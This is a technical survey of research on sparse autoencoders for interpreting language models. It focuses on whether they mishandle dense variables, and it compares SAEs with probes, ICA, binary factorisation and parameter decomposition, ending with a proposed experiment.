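The 2024 version concluded that SAEs fall short of labelled dictionaries for control. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) revised that conclusion in the ICLR version, which has the same title, after trying Gated and TopK SAEs. When trained on the task's prompts, these SAEs came close to the labelled dictionary while swapping just one latent for another. The TopK SAEs had three active latents per activation, matching the number of attributes, which fits the view that the right L0 matters a great deal.

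An SAE could pass this test without having a separate latent for each attribute. If it had one latent for every combination of names and order, swapping a single latent would change any attribute, but it would also overwrite the other two. To guard against this, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed. None of their SAEs had close to the 100,000 latents that a full set of combinations would require.

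The improvement hasn't been shown for SAEs trained on general text. The 2025 version adds a task in which a small model, trained on children's stories, completes a sentence about a child who loves both an animal and a sport. The TopK SAEs for this task were trained on the model's full training data, with k set to 32 or 64. Changing up to eight latents recovered only part of the labelled dictionary's effect.

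### Occlusion and over-splitting

Both versions describe two ways in which the L1-trained task SAEs went wrong, though the 2025 version moves them to an appendix.

Occlusion occurs when one variable hides another. One attention head uses both the single name and the repeated name to decide which words to attend to, and removing either from its activations changes the model's preference between them by about the same amount. With the best of four penalties, the SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 81–85% of the single names but only 5–10% of the repeated names. The gap appeared in all dictionaries, from 1,024 to 8,192 latents, and the SAEs found no more of the repeated names with any other penalty.

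Density is an unlikely explanation, because the two kinds of name should be about equally rare. But they differ in strength, with slightly longer directions for the single names. As Makelov and colleagues shrank those directions, the SAEs found steadily more of the repeated names. A stronger variable in the same activations can therefore be enough to make an SAE miss a sparse one that the model uses.

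The SAEs over-split the order of the names, typically using ten or more latents when one for each order would have been enough. Each latent fired on a small group of prompts with the same order, and the groups hardly overlapped and had no other obvious meaning. SAEs trained with other random seeds or on other samples of prompts split the attribute more similarly than expected by chance, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Makelov and colleagues also reproduced the effect with artificial data from two round clouds of points. A randomly initialised SAE with enough latents had a lower loss than one with a single latent per cloud, whatever the L1 penalty, presumably because the extra latents also captured some of the scatter within each cloud.

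This is the clearest known example of an SAE mishandling a dense binary variable in a language model. It differs somewhat from the critic's prediction, because the split latents didn't correspond to recognisable combinations such as "Mary comes first". It also comes from SAEs trained on one narrow task, where both sides of the 2024 exchange expected problems. The sparse-tasks argument is about SAEs trained on all kinds of text, so a better test of it is whether any variables stay dense across ordinary text.

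### Latents that fire on much of all text

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a dense latent as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words). Many researchers had suspected that such latents were a by-product of training, and some had added penalties to get rid of them.

Few latents are dense. In the last layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, 21 latents concerned with initial letters make up 20% of the dense ones. This implies about 105 dense latents in a dictionary of roughly 16,000, or less than 1%. But they fire so often that, on average, at least ten of them must be active on each token. The last two layers have more dense latents than the middle of the model does.

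To find out where dense latents come from, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on the last layer and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, the new SAE had about as many dense latents as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. If SAE training always made some latents dense, new ones should have appeared after the removal. The density therefore comes from particular directions in the model's activations.

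Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, as Dorrell's analysis predicts for graded variables that are rarely at their lowest value. Sun and colleagues found such pairs in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma.

They were able to say something about what many of the latents track:

| What the latents track | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph | Before layer 10 | Rank correlation above 0.4 |
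| Distance from the start of the text | All layers | Rank correlation above 0.4 |
| Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers | AUROC of about 0.8 |
| The current topic of the passage | Middle layers | Steering changes what the model writes |
| How uncertain the next-word prediction is | Last layer | Removing the direction changes the uncertainty |
| First letter of the next word | Last layer | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |
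| The direction of greatest variance | Many layers | Cosine above 0.75 |

Correlations with position or word class show only that the information is present. The evidence on uncertainty is stronger. Some latents in the last layer lie mostly in directions that have little direct effect on which word the model predicts. Removing one of these directions changed the spread of the predicted probabilities much more than removing a random latent did. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues held fixed the rescaling of the activation before the output, which suggests that the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through that rescaling. But other latents of the same kind had almost no effect.

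The topic latents are the strangest, because what they separate changes from passage to passage. In one passage, a pair of them separated facts about a casino from the search for its buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered activations towards one latent of a pair and used another language model to judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the eleven pairs that steered best, the judgement was uncertain in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53–80% when they came from elsewhere. A pair's direction may work like a register that holds the current topic, or it may represent a general property that people find hard to name.

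These results support the dense-variable view on one important point, that tasks share some variables and those variables are dense even over all the training data. Position, uncertainty and topic matter to almost every prediction, whatever the text is about. But the results don't show that the SAE found the right variables. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents fire together so often that a mixture of the true directions would reconstruct the activations equally well. They suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse variables, and they have explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

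### What SAEs leave unexplained

Dense variables might also be in the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that this error falls towards a constant above zero as dictionaries grow, and suggested that activations may contain components, such as random noise, whose structure is too dense for SAE latents to capture.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how much of the error x − x̂ a linear map can predict from the activation x. If an SAE has no latent for some direction d, its error contains d(dᵀx), which is a linear function of x, so a good linear prediction suggests that the SAE is missing whole directions. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the maps explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. Some of that could come from SAEs understating every activation, but that alone would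 give the predicted error a cosine near 1 with x, and the actual cosine was about 0.5.

The predictable part shrank as the dictionaries grew, as one would expect on the sparse-tasks view, since larger SAEs would find latents for more of the rare variables. But the trend suggests that it wouldn't shrink to zero, so there may be some directions that SAEs of any size would fail to learn.

In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude at the same L0, and it fell when L0 rose. This pattern would appear if many variables were active at once and the SAE had to leave some out, because new latents don't help if the SAE can't use more of them at once. It would also appear if the variables weren't stored as directions at all. In some other layers, this part of the error did fall somewhat as dictionaries grew.

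When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a stronger, iterative one, the total error fell by 3–5% but the unpredictable part hardly changed, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause. New SAEs trained on the unpredictable part did modestly worse than SAEs trained on the predictable part. They left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54%, and their latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. The unpredictable part still affects the model's predictions, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to the part's size.

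So the errors are compatible with dense variables, but they don't identify any. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel to SAEs alongside the sparse latents, which would be sensible if the missing directions are dense.

### SAE latents against plain probes

If SAE latents correspond to a model's variables, they should make it easier to detect concepts from few or poor examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

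For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. To keep the comparison fair, they selected the best method on validation data and tested whether including the SAE probes among the options improved results on new data.

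With plenty of balanced data, the validation data favoured an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option slightly lowered the average score. They then made the tasks harder:

- With as few as two training examples, or with one class making up only 5% of the data, adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average.
- When up to half of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression.
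- When the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, SAE probes usually did worse than logistic regression.

One of these last tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The SAE had a latent for mentions of living rooms, but the probe also relied on others, including one for scientific equipment. Using only the most relevant latent improved the score on shifted data by 0.024. The problem here was the probe's use of additional latents, since the SAE had learned a suitable one.

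Density doesn't explain the disappointing results very well. Living rooms are rare in ordinary text, and SAEs should be good at rare concepts. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes. This agrees with the claim in *Sparse but Wrong* that most published SAEs are too sparse, but it could also mean only that a higher L0 preserves more information. The number of latents in the dictionary made little difference. The labels also describe human concepts that the model may not use as single variables, and a plain probe can combine any useful directions.

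### The text or the network

Even an easily interpreted latent may reflect clusters in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Researchers can check for this by training an SAE on a network with random weights. A participant in the 2024 exchange had done this with Pythia-70M, a small language model. Most latents from the random network fired on more than 10% of tokens with no visible pattern, and the most interesting ones fired on a single word. With everything randomised except the vectors that represent the input words, the best latents fired on small groups of words such as "make", "makes" and "making". The latents from the trained network looked much better.

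Heap and colleagues also compared trained and random weights, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each latent by having a language model explain when the latent fires, then use that explanation to judge whether it fired on highlighted words. In the smallest model, random weights gave fairly low scores, in line with the earlier test. In the largest, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Explained variance was also broadly similar.

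They ran a further control in which each word got a new random vector every time it occurred. Scores then fell to near chance. Random layers therefore seem to need only a consistent vector for each word to produce latents that score well. A simple argument shows why this could happen. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then a random matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

which is a sparse sum with the same strengths z and new directions WD. An SAE can find those directions even though W has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also saw signs in toy experiments that random networks make data somewhat sparser than it was, and they leave open which effect matters more.

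The latents themselves differed between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different words. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, each latent's activation stayed concentrated on one or a few words at every layer. Training therefore changes what SAEs find, but the usual scores don't reflect the change, much as they didn't reflect the frozen parts of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained.

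Trained and random weights were much easier to tell apart in the chess experiments of Karvonen and colleagues. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its rare patterns already correspond to meaning. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork needn't be rare. Readable, sparse latents are therefore weaker evidence about the network in language than in chess, and they support the sparse-tasks view less than they may seem to.

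### Why there is no full answer key

Determining how many of a language model's variables are dense would require a list of those variables made without using an SAE. The closest thing to one is the labelled dictionary for GPT-2, which covers three attributes of one sentence pattern and required a detailed earlier study of the attention heads. Makelov and colleagues tried other sets of attributes, but none did better, and one richer set ended up approximating the same directions. They accept that quite different descriptions could fit the model equally well.

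Counting sparse latents gives little evidence of how many of a model's own variables are sparse. More than 99% of the SAE latents for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B are sparse by Sun and colleagues' definition, but the SAE's training rewarded sparsity. Their survey could also miss dense variables. If an SAE had split one into many sparse latents, as happened with the order of names in GPT-2, none of those latents would fire often enough to be included.

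The experiments that remove or change directions are more informative. They show that a small part of Gemma's activations is dense on ordinary text and that the model uses at least some of it. The best evidence for a large number of rare variables is that bigger dictionaries keep reducing the predictable error. The same model could have many sparse variables for particular tasks and a smaller set of dense ones that most tasks share. Nobody has measured how many of the sparse latents are combinations of variables that are dense within their task, which is the question the two sides of the 2024 exchange disagreed about.

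## How to tell which case holds, and which methods fit dense variables

Someone who trains an SAE on an unfamiliar network has no list of true variables to compare its latents with. A few checks can still show whether the latents are likely to be combinations of those variables, though each result usually has more than one explanation.

### Checks that need no ground truth

The easiest check is to run the same interpretability tests on the layer's own channels as on the latents. In the Sokoban network, single channels detected the next move better than the latents did. The check is most promising where activations can't be negative, as after a ReLU. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) proves that if such a layer represents mutually exclusive categories in linearly readable form, with as little squared activity as possible, each neuron responds to at most one category. Many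 layers aren't under these constraints, so unreadable channels don't prove superposition, because the variables may only be rotated relative to the channels.

Counting the dimensions that hold, say, 99% of the variance also helps. For the drawing network the count would be at most fifty, so finding thousands of latents would be a reason to doubt that they match the network's true variables. *Projecting Assumptions* used this count on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and found that different parts of speech filled different numbers of dimensions. But there can be more variables than dimensions, as in the pentagon, which fits five variables into two dimensions.

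A direction's variance also doesn't measure how much the network uses it. If the output layer multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much squared error to the output as an equal error along the second. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained SAEs on synthetic data with this kind of scaling. Undoing the scaling raised the SAEs' average cosine with the true directions from 0.50 to 0.84 when they had generated the factors before the scaling, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they had generated the factors after it. So no single rescaling is right for all data.

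Another check is to enlarge the dictionary. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on a language model with 67 million parameters. The number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary, and a geometric comparison confirmed that the larger transcoders were splitting old latents. Growth alone wouldn't have shown splitting, because a larger dictionary should also find rarer variables.

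With a fixed L1 penalty, latents that a larger dictionary adds for new variables should lower the reconstruction error, while latents for combinations of variables that already have latents should mainly lower L0. For example, the groups of four described earlier roughly halve L0 for 64 fair bits without improving an already exact reconstruction. This check needs more than two dictionary sizes because Peng and colleagues saw some splitting reverse in even larger SAEs.

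If the latents are combinations, several of them should jointly encode one simple variable. In the two-bit state code, the first bit is on exactly when "first only" or "both" fires. No two of the latents "first only", "second only" and "both" fire together, and √2 times the "both" direction equals the sum of the other two directions. An investigator can search a dictionary for such triples without labels. But latents that divide a circle into arcs can have similar geometry, so a triple suggests that the latents are combinations without proving it.

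Candidate labels allow a stronger test. For objects with a colour and a shape, one can test whether each activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves that such vectors are unique only up to a shift. Adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all the sums unchanged. The difference between the red and blue vectors is therefore well defined, but the red vector alone is defined only after the colour vectors are centred. A good fit shows that the activations can be described simply in terms of colour and shape, but the network may not use that description.

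Interventions give the best evidence. One test starts with an activation where only the first bit is on and adds the direction of the latent that fires for the second bit alone. If each bit has its own latent, the second latent turns on and the first doesn't change. In the state code, neither single-bit latent fires after the addition and the "both" latent fires instead, so the latents can't be edited independently.

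The difference is larger for combinations missing from the data. The state-code encoder described earlier activates no latent for a state that doesn't have one, so the SAE reconstructs that state as if every bit in the group were off. A network that uses the bits separately should still give the right output, as the drawing network did for the unicorn. If the output is wrong, the result is ambiguous, because the edited activation may be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

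*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on synthetic data. In a small version, variable 1 appears with 2 and variable 2 with 3 in the training data, but 1 never appears with 3, and the test uses that missing pair. SAEs and linear probes both did badly on new combinations. Replacing the SAE's encoder with an iterative solver didn't solve the problem, but the same solver did almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, so the errors came mainly from the learned directions.

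O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that when variables outnumber dimensions, an ordinary SAE encoder can't recover every sparse code exactly, even when a better method could. The proof doesn't cover variables that each have their own dimension, so an SAE's failure on new combinations of those variables needs another explanation.

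### Principal and independent components

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance, so it can't separate independent variables whose variances are equal. A bit that adds a vector of length 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p) along that vector. If two independent fair bits add perpendicular vectors, every direction in the plane of those vectors has variance 0.25, so PCA could return any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane. With the same perpendicular vectors but densities of 50% and 20%, the variances would be 0.25 and 0.16, and PCA would find both bits' directions.

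Independent component analysis (ICA) centres the data and rescales them so that every direction has variance 1, which is called whitening. It then looks for the rotation that makes the values along each axis as far from Gaussian as possible. This works because a mixture of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

Excess kurtosis is one measure of the distance from a Gaussian:

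κ = (average fourth power of the deviation from the mean) / variance² − 3

It is 0 for a Gaussian and positive for a variable that is usually near its mean but occasionally far from it. For a bit, the fourth-power average is p(1 − p)(1 − 3p(1 − p)), so

κ = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

A bit with density 1% has an excess kurtosis of 95. A fair bit has −2, the lowest value possible for any variable, so it is far from Gaussian in the other direction. For a bit with density p, excess kurtosis changes sign where p(1 − p) = 1/6, which gives p = (1 − 1/√3)/2, or about 21%, and again at about 79%.

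For two independent bits with the same density, a direction at angle θ from the first bit has excess kurtosis

κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This equals κ along the bits and κ/2 along the diagonals, so the bits have the highest kurtosis of any direction when κ is positive and the lowest when it is negative. A method that maximizes kurtosis, as one might when looking for sparse variables, therefore finds the bits when their density is below 21% and the diagonals when it is between 21% and 79%. A method that maximizes the absolute value of kurtosis finds the bits in both cases. When κ is zero, kurtosis is zero in every direction and the method needs another measure, such as skewness.

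For two fair bits, after whitening:

| Measure | Along the bits | Along the diagonals | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Excess kurtosis | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of log cosh | 0.434 | 0.389 | 0.375 |
| Average absolute value | 1 | 0.707 | 0.798 |

PCA uses only the first row. The bits are furthest from Gaussian by kurtosis or by log cosh, a common choice in ICA software. The last row is what an L1 penalty would measure on these data, and minimising it picks the diagonals, which score lower than the bits once density reaches only about 9%. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes SAEs as ICA with an added noise model. That comparison can mislead for dense bits, because SAEs favour sparse components and ICA doesn't necessarily.

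In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to three language models. Annotators could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components, 127 of them with high confidence, and the components were about as good as public SAEs at detecting concepts from a few directions. These results are encouraging for ICA in general, but they give little evidence about dense variables, because the example components listed in the paper have excess kurtosis between 23 and 298, as bits with densities between about 3.6% and 0.3% would.

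*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found ICA's directions less interpretable than an SAE's, even after limiting how many could be active at once. Liu and Han attribute ICA's poor record partly to standard software that often fails to converge on language-model activations. One of their fixes is to divide each activation by its length. This would be a mistake for a small system of bits, because (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the vector the first bit adds then depends on whether the second is on.

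ICA finds at most one component per dimension, so it suits variables that aren't in superposition but can't recover all the variables when they outnumber the dimensions. It also assumes that the variables are independent, and the states of neighbouring squares on a game board aren't.

### Methods built for on-off variables

If a researcher knows that the variables are switches, each either 0 or 1, that constraint can identify them in place of the sparsity an SAE relies on. *Learning Binary Latent Variable Models* (2018) gives the condition, called rigidity. Without noise, the switches are unique if no weighted sum of two or more of them takes only the values 0 and 1. Two independent switches meet this condition, since their sum reaches 2 and their difference reaches −1. The condition doesn't depend on how often the switches are on, but it can fail when some combinations never occur. If two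 switches are never on together, their sum is also a switch, which is on when either of them is. The "mine" and "theirs" indicators for an Othello square fail this way, because their sum is the indicator for "not empty".

*Matrix Factorization with Binary Components* (Slawski, Hein and Lutsik, 2014) turns this idea into an algorithm. Applied to activations, it would choose about as many inputs as there are switches, picking them so that a switch's values on those inputs determine its values on all the others. It would then try every on-off setting for the chosen inputs, fill in the rest by linear algebra, and keep the settings whose filled-in values are all 0 or 1. The settings it keeps are the switches, and solving a linear system then gives their directions.

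The amount of computation doubles with each extra switch but grows only linearly with the number of inputs. They report shortcuts that make even 80 components feasible. The standard case here is random fair bits, whose density of one half is the worst case for an SAE. For these bits, they prove that the answer is unique with a probability that rapidly approaches 1. By the leading term of their bound, the chance of a second solution for 64 bits and 100 inputs is about 5 in 100 million. The sparsity theorem discussed earlier assumed 6 × 10¹⁹ samples for 32 active variables out of 64, but it also covers superposition, which this result doesn't.

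A polynomial-time alternative exists when the directions are perpendicular. If fair switches take the values −1 and 1, the table of inner products between centred activations is a positive sum with one term per switch. *Linear Independence of Random Boolean Tensor Powers at the Dimension Threshold* (2026) gives conditions under which such a sum is unique and a known algorithm recovers it. These guarantees assume exact data. Slawski and colleagues also have an approximate version, which they used to separate cell types in blood samples. However, a trained network's switches may be noisier and may vary in strength.

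Some SAEs also restrict their latents to 0 and 1. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, found that this made latents easier to interpret but raised the reconstruction error and produced more uninterpretable latents that fire very often. After adjusting for frequency, ordinary latents scored slightly better on interpretability. For fair bits, the restriction wouldn't prevent latents from representing combinations, because "both bits are on" is as much an on-off variable as either bit. Something else has to penalize latents that represent combinations, and the entropy term used for training in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) could do this.

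### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that allows the shortest description of the activations. If someone sends each latent's value separately, a latent that fires with probability p costs on average

H(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Two fair bits with one latent each take 2 bits per input to encode. The state code's three latents each fire on a quarter of inputs and take 2.43 bits in total, although their L0 is lower. For 64 fair bits, one latent per bit takes 64 bits, and the code with groups of four takes 81. For independent switches, no code is shorter than the true one at any density, because the latents' separate code lengths can't add up to less than the entropy of the whole code, and the true code reaches that minimum.

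When two bits are each on half the time, the state code becomes the shorter one once their correlation exceeds about 0.53. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard splitting as justified in such cases, because the combination is common enough to warrant its own latent. That is reasonable for summarizing the data, but a network can still use two strongly correlated variables separately.

The procedure is to fix an acceptable reconstruction error, train SAEs of different sizes and sparsities that meet it, round their activations as coarsely as the error allows, and compare the entropies of the rounded activations. On images of handwritten digits, the chosen SAE had latents for pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents close to whole digits, and denser ones had latents for small fragments.

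Ayonrinde and colleagues also give a quick upper bound on the description length, L0 × (B + log₂D), where D is the dictionary size and B is the number of bits per activation. This bound gives the wrong ranking for dense switches. With B = 0, it gives 192 bits for the true code of the 64-bit system and 119 for the groups of four. The bound uses log₂D bits to identify each active latent, which is wasteful when half the latents are active, so an investigator who suspects dense variables should compute the entropies instead.

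Description length can only be used to choose among dictionaries that are already trained. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) instead adds a penalty to the training loss for each latent in use, equal to that latent's largest activation. In the two-bit example, the "both" latent would add a penalty of √2 once, but it reduces the L1 term by 0.146λ per input. At λ = 0.1, the total L1 reduction exceeds √2 after about 100 inputs, so the added penalty would have to grow with the dataset to prevent composed latents.

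### SAEs for other geometries, and probes

According to the theory in *Projecting Assumptions*, a latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of latents. In the paper's experiments on synthetic clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

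Their own design, SpaDE, compares an activation with a set of stored points, called prototypes, and activates the latents of the nearest ones, with strengths that add up to 1. In their two-dimensional test, one SpaDE latent reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate, while ReLU and JumpReLU stayed below about 0.5. SpaDE also reached an F1 of 1 for parts of speech in the artificial grammar.

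The researchers acknowledge that all of these concepts were mutually exclusive. Two independent switches, though, produce four data points. Training pulls SpaDE's prototypes towards the data, so the natural solution is one prototype per combination. The design might suit a single Othello square, which is always in exactly one of three states, but not a whole board.

For variables that a researcher can already name, labelled probes are simpler than any of these methods. A switch that is on half the time is the easiest kind to train on because its two classes are the same size. Under superposition, linear probes need many more dimensions than nonlinear methods. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering 100 active variables out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and 20,000 with a linear one. Linear probes don't have this disadvantage without superposition,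 but they can still find only the variables that someone has labelled.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition looks for parts of the network's computation instead of parts of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A small auxiliary network predicts which pieces the current input needs, and training removes random amounts of the others while requiring the output to stay the same. A penalty keeps the number of needed pieces low.

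The method was tested on toy models of superposition whose true directions are known, with five variables in two dimensions and 40 in ten. The pieces it found matched those directions with an average cosine of 1.000. When an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, was added to the models, the method found only as many pieces for it as the matrix has dimensions, even with many spare pieces available.

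Here, spare pieces don't favor learning combinations of the variables, because the pieces must add up to the original weights and the unneeded ones must be removable in any mixture. If a linear layer reads two independent switches, each on with probability p, any piece that reads a nonzero value changes the output and so counts as needed. Extra pieces can therefore only raise the count. Reading the switches separately needs 2p pieces on average, while reading the first switch and the difference between the two needs 3p − 2p². These counts match those of the two sparse codes compared earlier, so the true decomposition needs fewer pieces only when the density p is below one half, however many spare pieces there are.

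Variables that are always in use remain a problem. The pieces of the inserted matrix were needed on almost every input, and they didn't align with any particular axes. In another toy model, an output matrix was split into 50 pieces that behaved as a single block. The same would probably happen to the drawing network's fifty numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues, who scaled the approach up in 2026, assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input.

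In their language model, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as they increased the number available eightfold. That is good evidence against splitting, but removing the pieces marked as unneeded was not entirely harmless. When an optimiser searched for the most damaging removals, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such searches would be undesirable.

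*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by decomposing only what the network does on chosen data. The choice of data matters for dense variables because data from one narrow task can turn a variable that is rare in general into one that every input uses, and nothing in the method then favors separating it from the others. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ties each piece more closely to the activation directions it reads and writes, which should make the pieces easier to compare with an SAE's latents.

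### The experiment that would settle most

The synthetic test proposed earlier raises the density of 64 switches that each have their own dimension. A family of trained networks would settle more, if density, the number of variables and width changed separately. Suppose a network reads instructions such as "switch 7 on" and then answers a question about one switch, or about whether two switches agree. Researchers can set the density through the instructions while asking about every switch equally often. Four versions would cover the main comparisons:

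| Version | Switches | Density | Width | Average number on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 64 | 10% | 512 | 6.4 |
| Denser | 64 | 50% | 512 | 32 |
| More switches | 320 | 10% | 512 | 32 |
| Narrower | 64 | 10% | 48 | 6.4 |

The third version is included because raising the density also raises the number of switches that are on. If SAEs fail equally on the second and third versions, the number of switches on matters more than density. The experiment doesn't include a network that is both dense and narrow, because such a network might fail to store all its switches, and we would then wrongly attribute its failure to the SAE.

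Before training any SAE, the researchers would use probes and interventions to confirm that each network stores and uses every switch, and would measure how much the directions overlap. They would then train SAEs on each network as in the synthetic test, with one or 16 latents per switch, and add an ordinary TopK SAE for comparison. As a baseline, predicting that a switch is always on would give an F1 of 0.18 at a density of 10% and 0.67 at 50%.

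If density causes the failures, the denser network should produce the most composed latents. If superposition causes them, SAEs should do worst on the narrower network. Good results on all four networks would suggest that wrong settings caused the earlier failures. Running ICA and a binary factorisation on the same activations would show whether the switches could be recovered without labels.

An extension would test the sparse-tasks argument directly by giving the network 1, 8 or 64 equally common tasks, each with eight switches of its own that are on half the time. Each input would involve only one task, so the density within a task would stay at 50% while the overall density fell from 50% to 6% and then to 0.8%. A dictionary of 1,024 latents could hold all 255 combinations of switches for one task, about half of the 2,040 for eight tasks, and 6% of the 16,320 for 64. If the argument is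 right, latents for single switches should replace latents for combinations as the number of tasks grows. Making some tasks far more common than others would show whether the common ones keep their latents for combinations.
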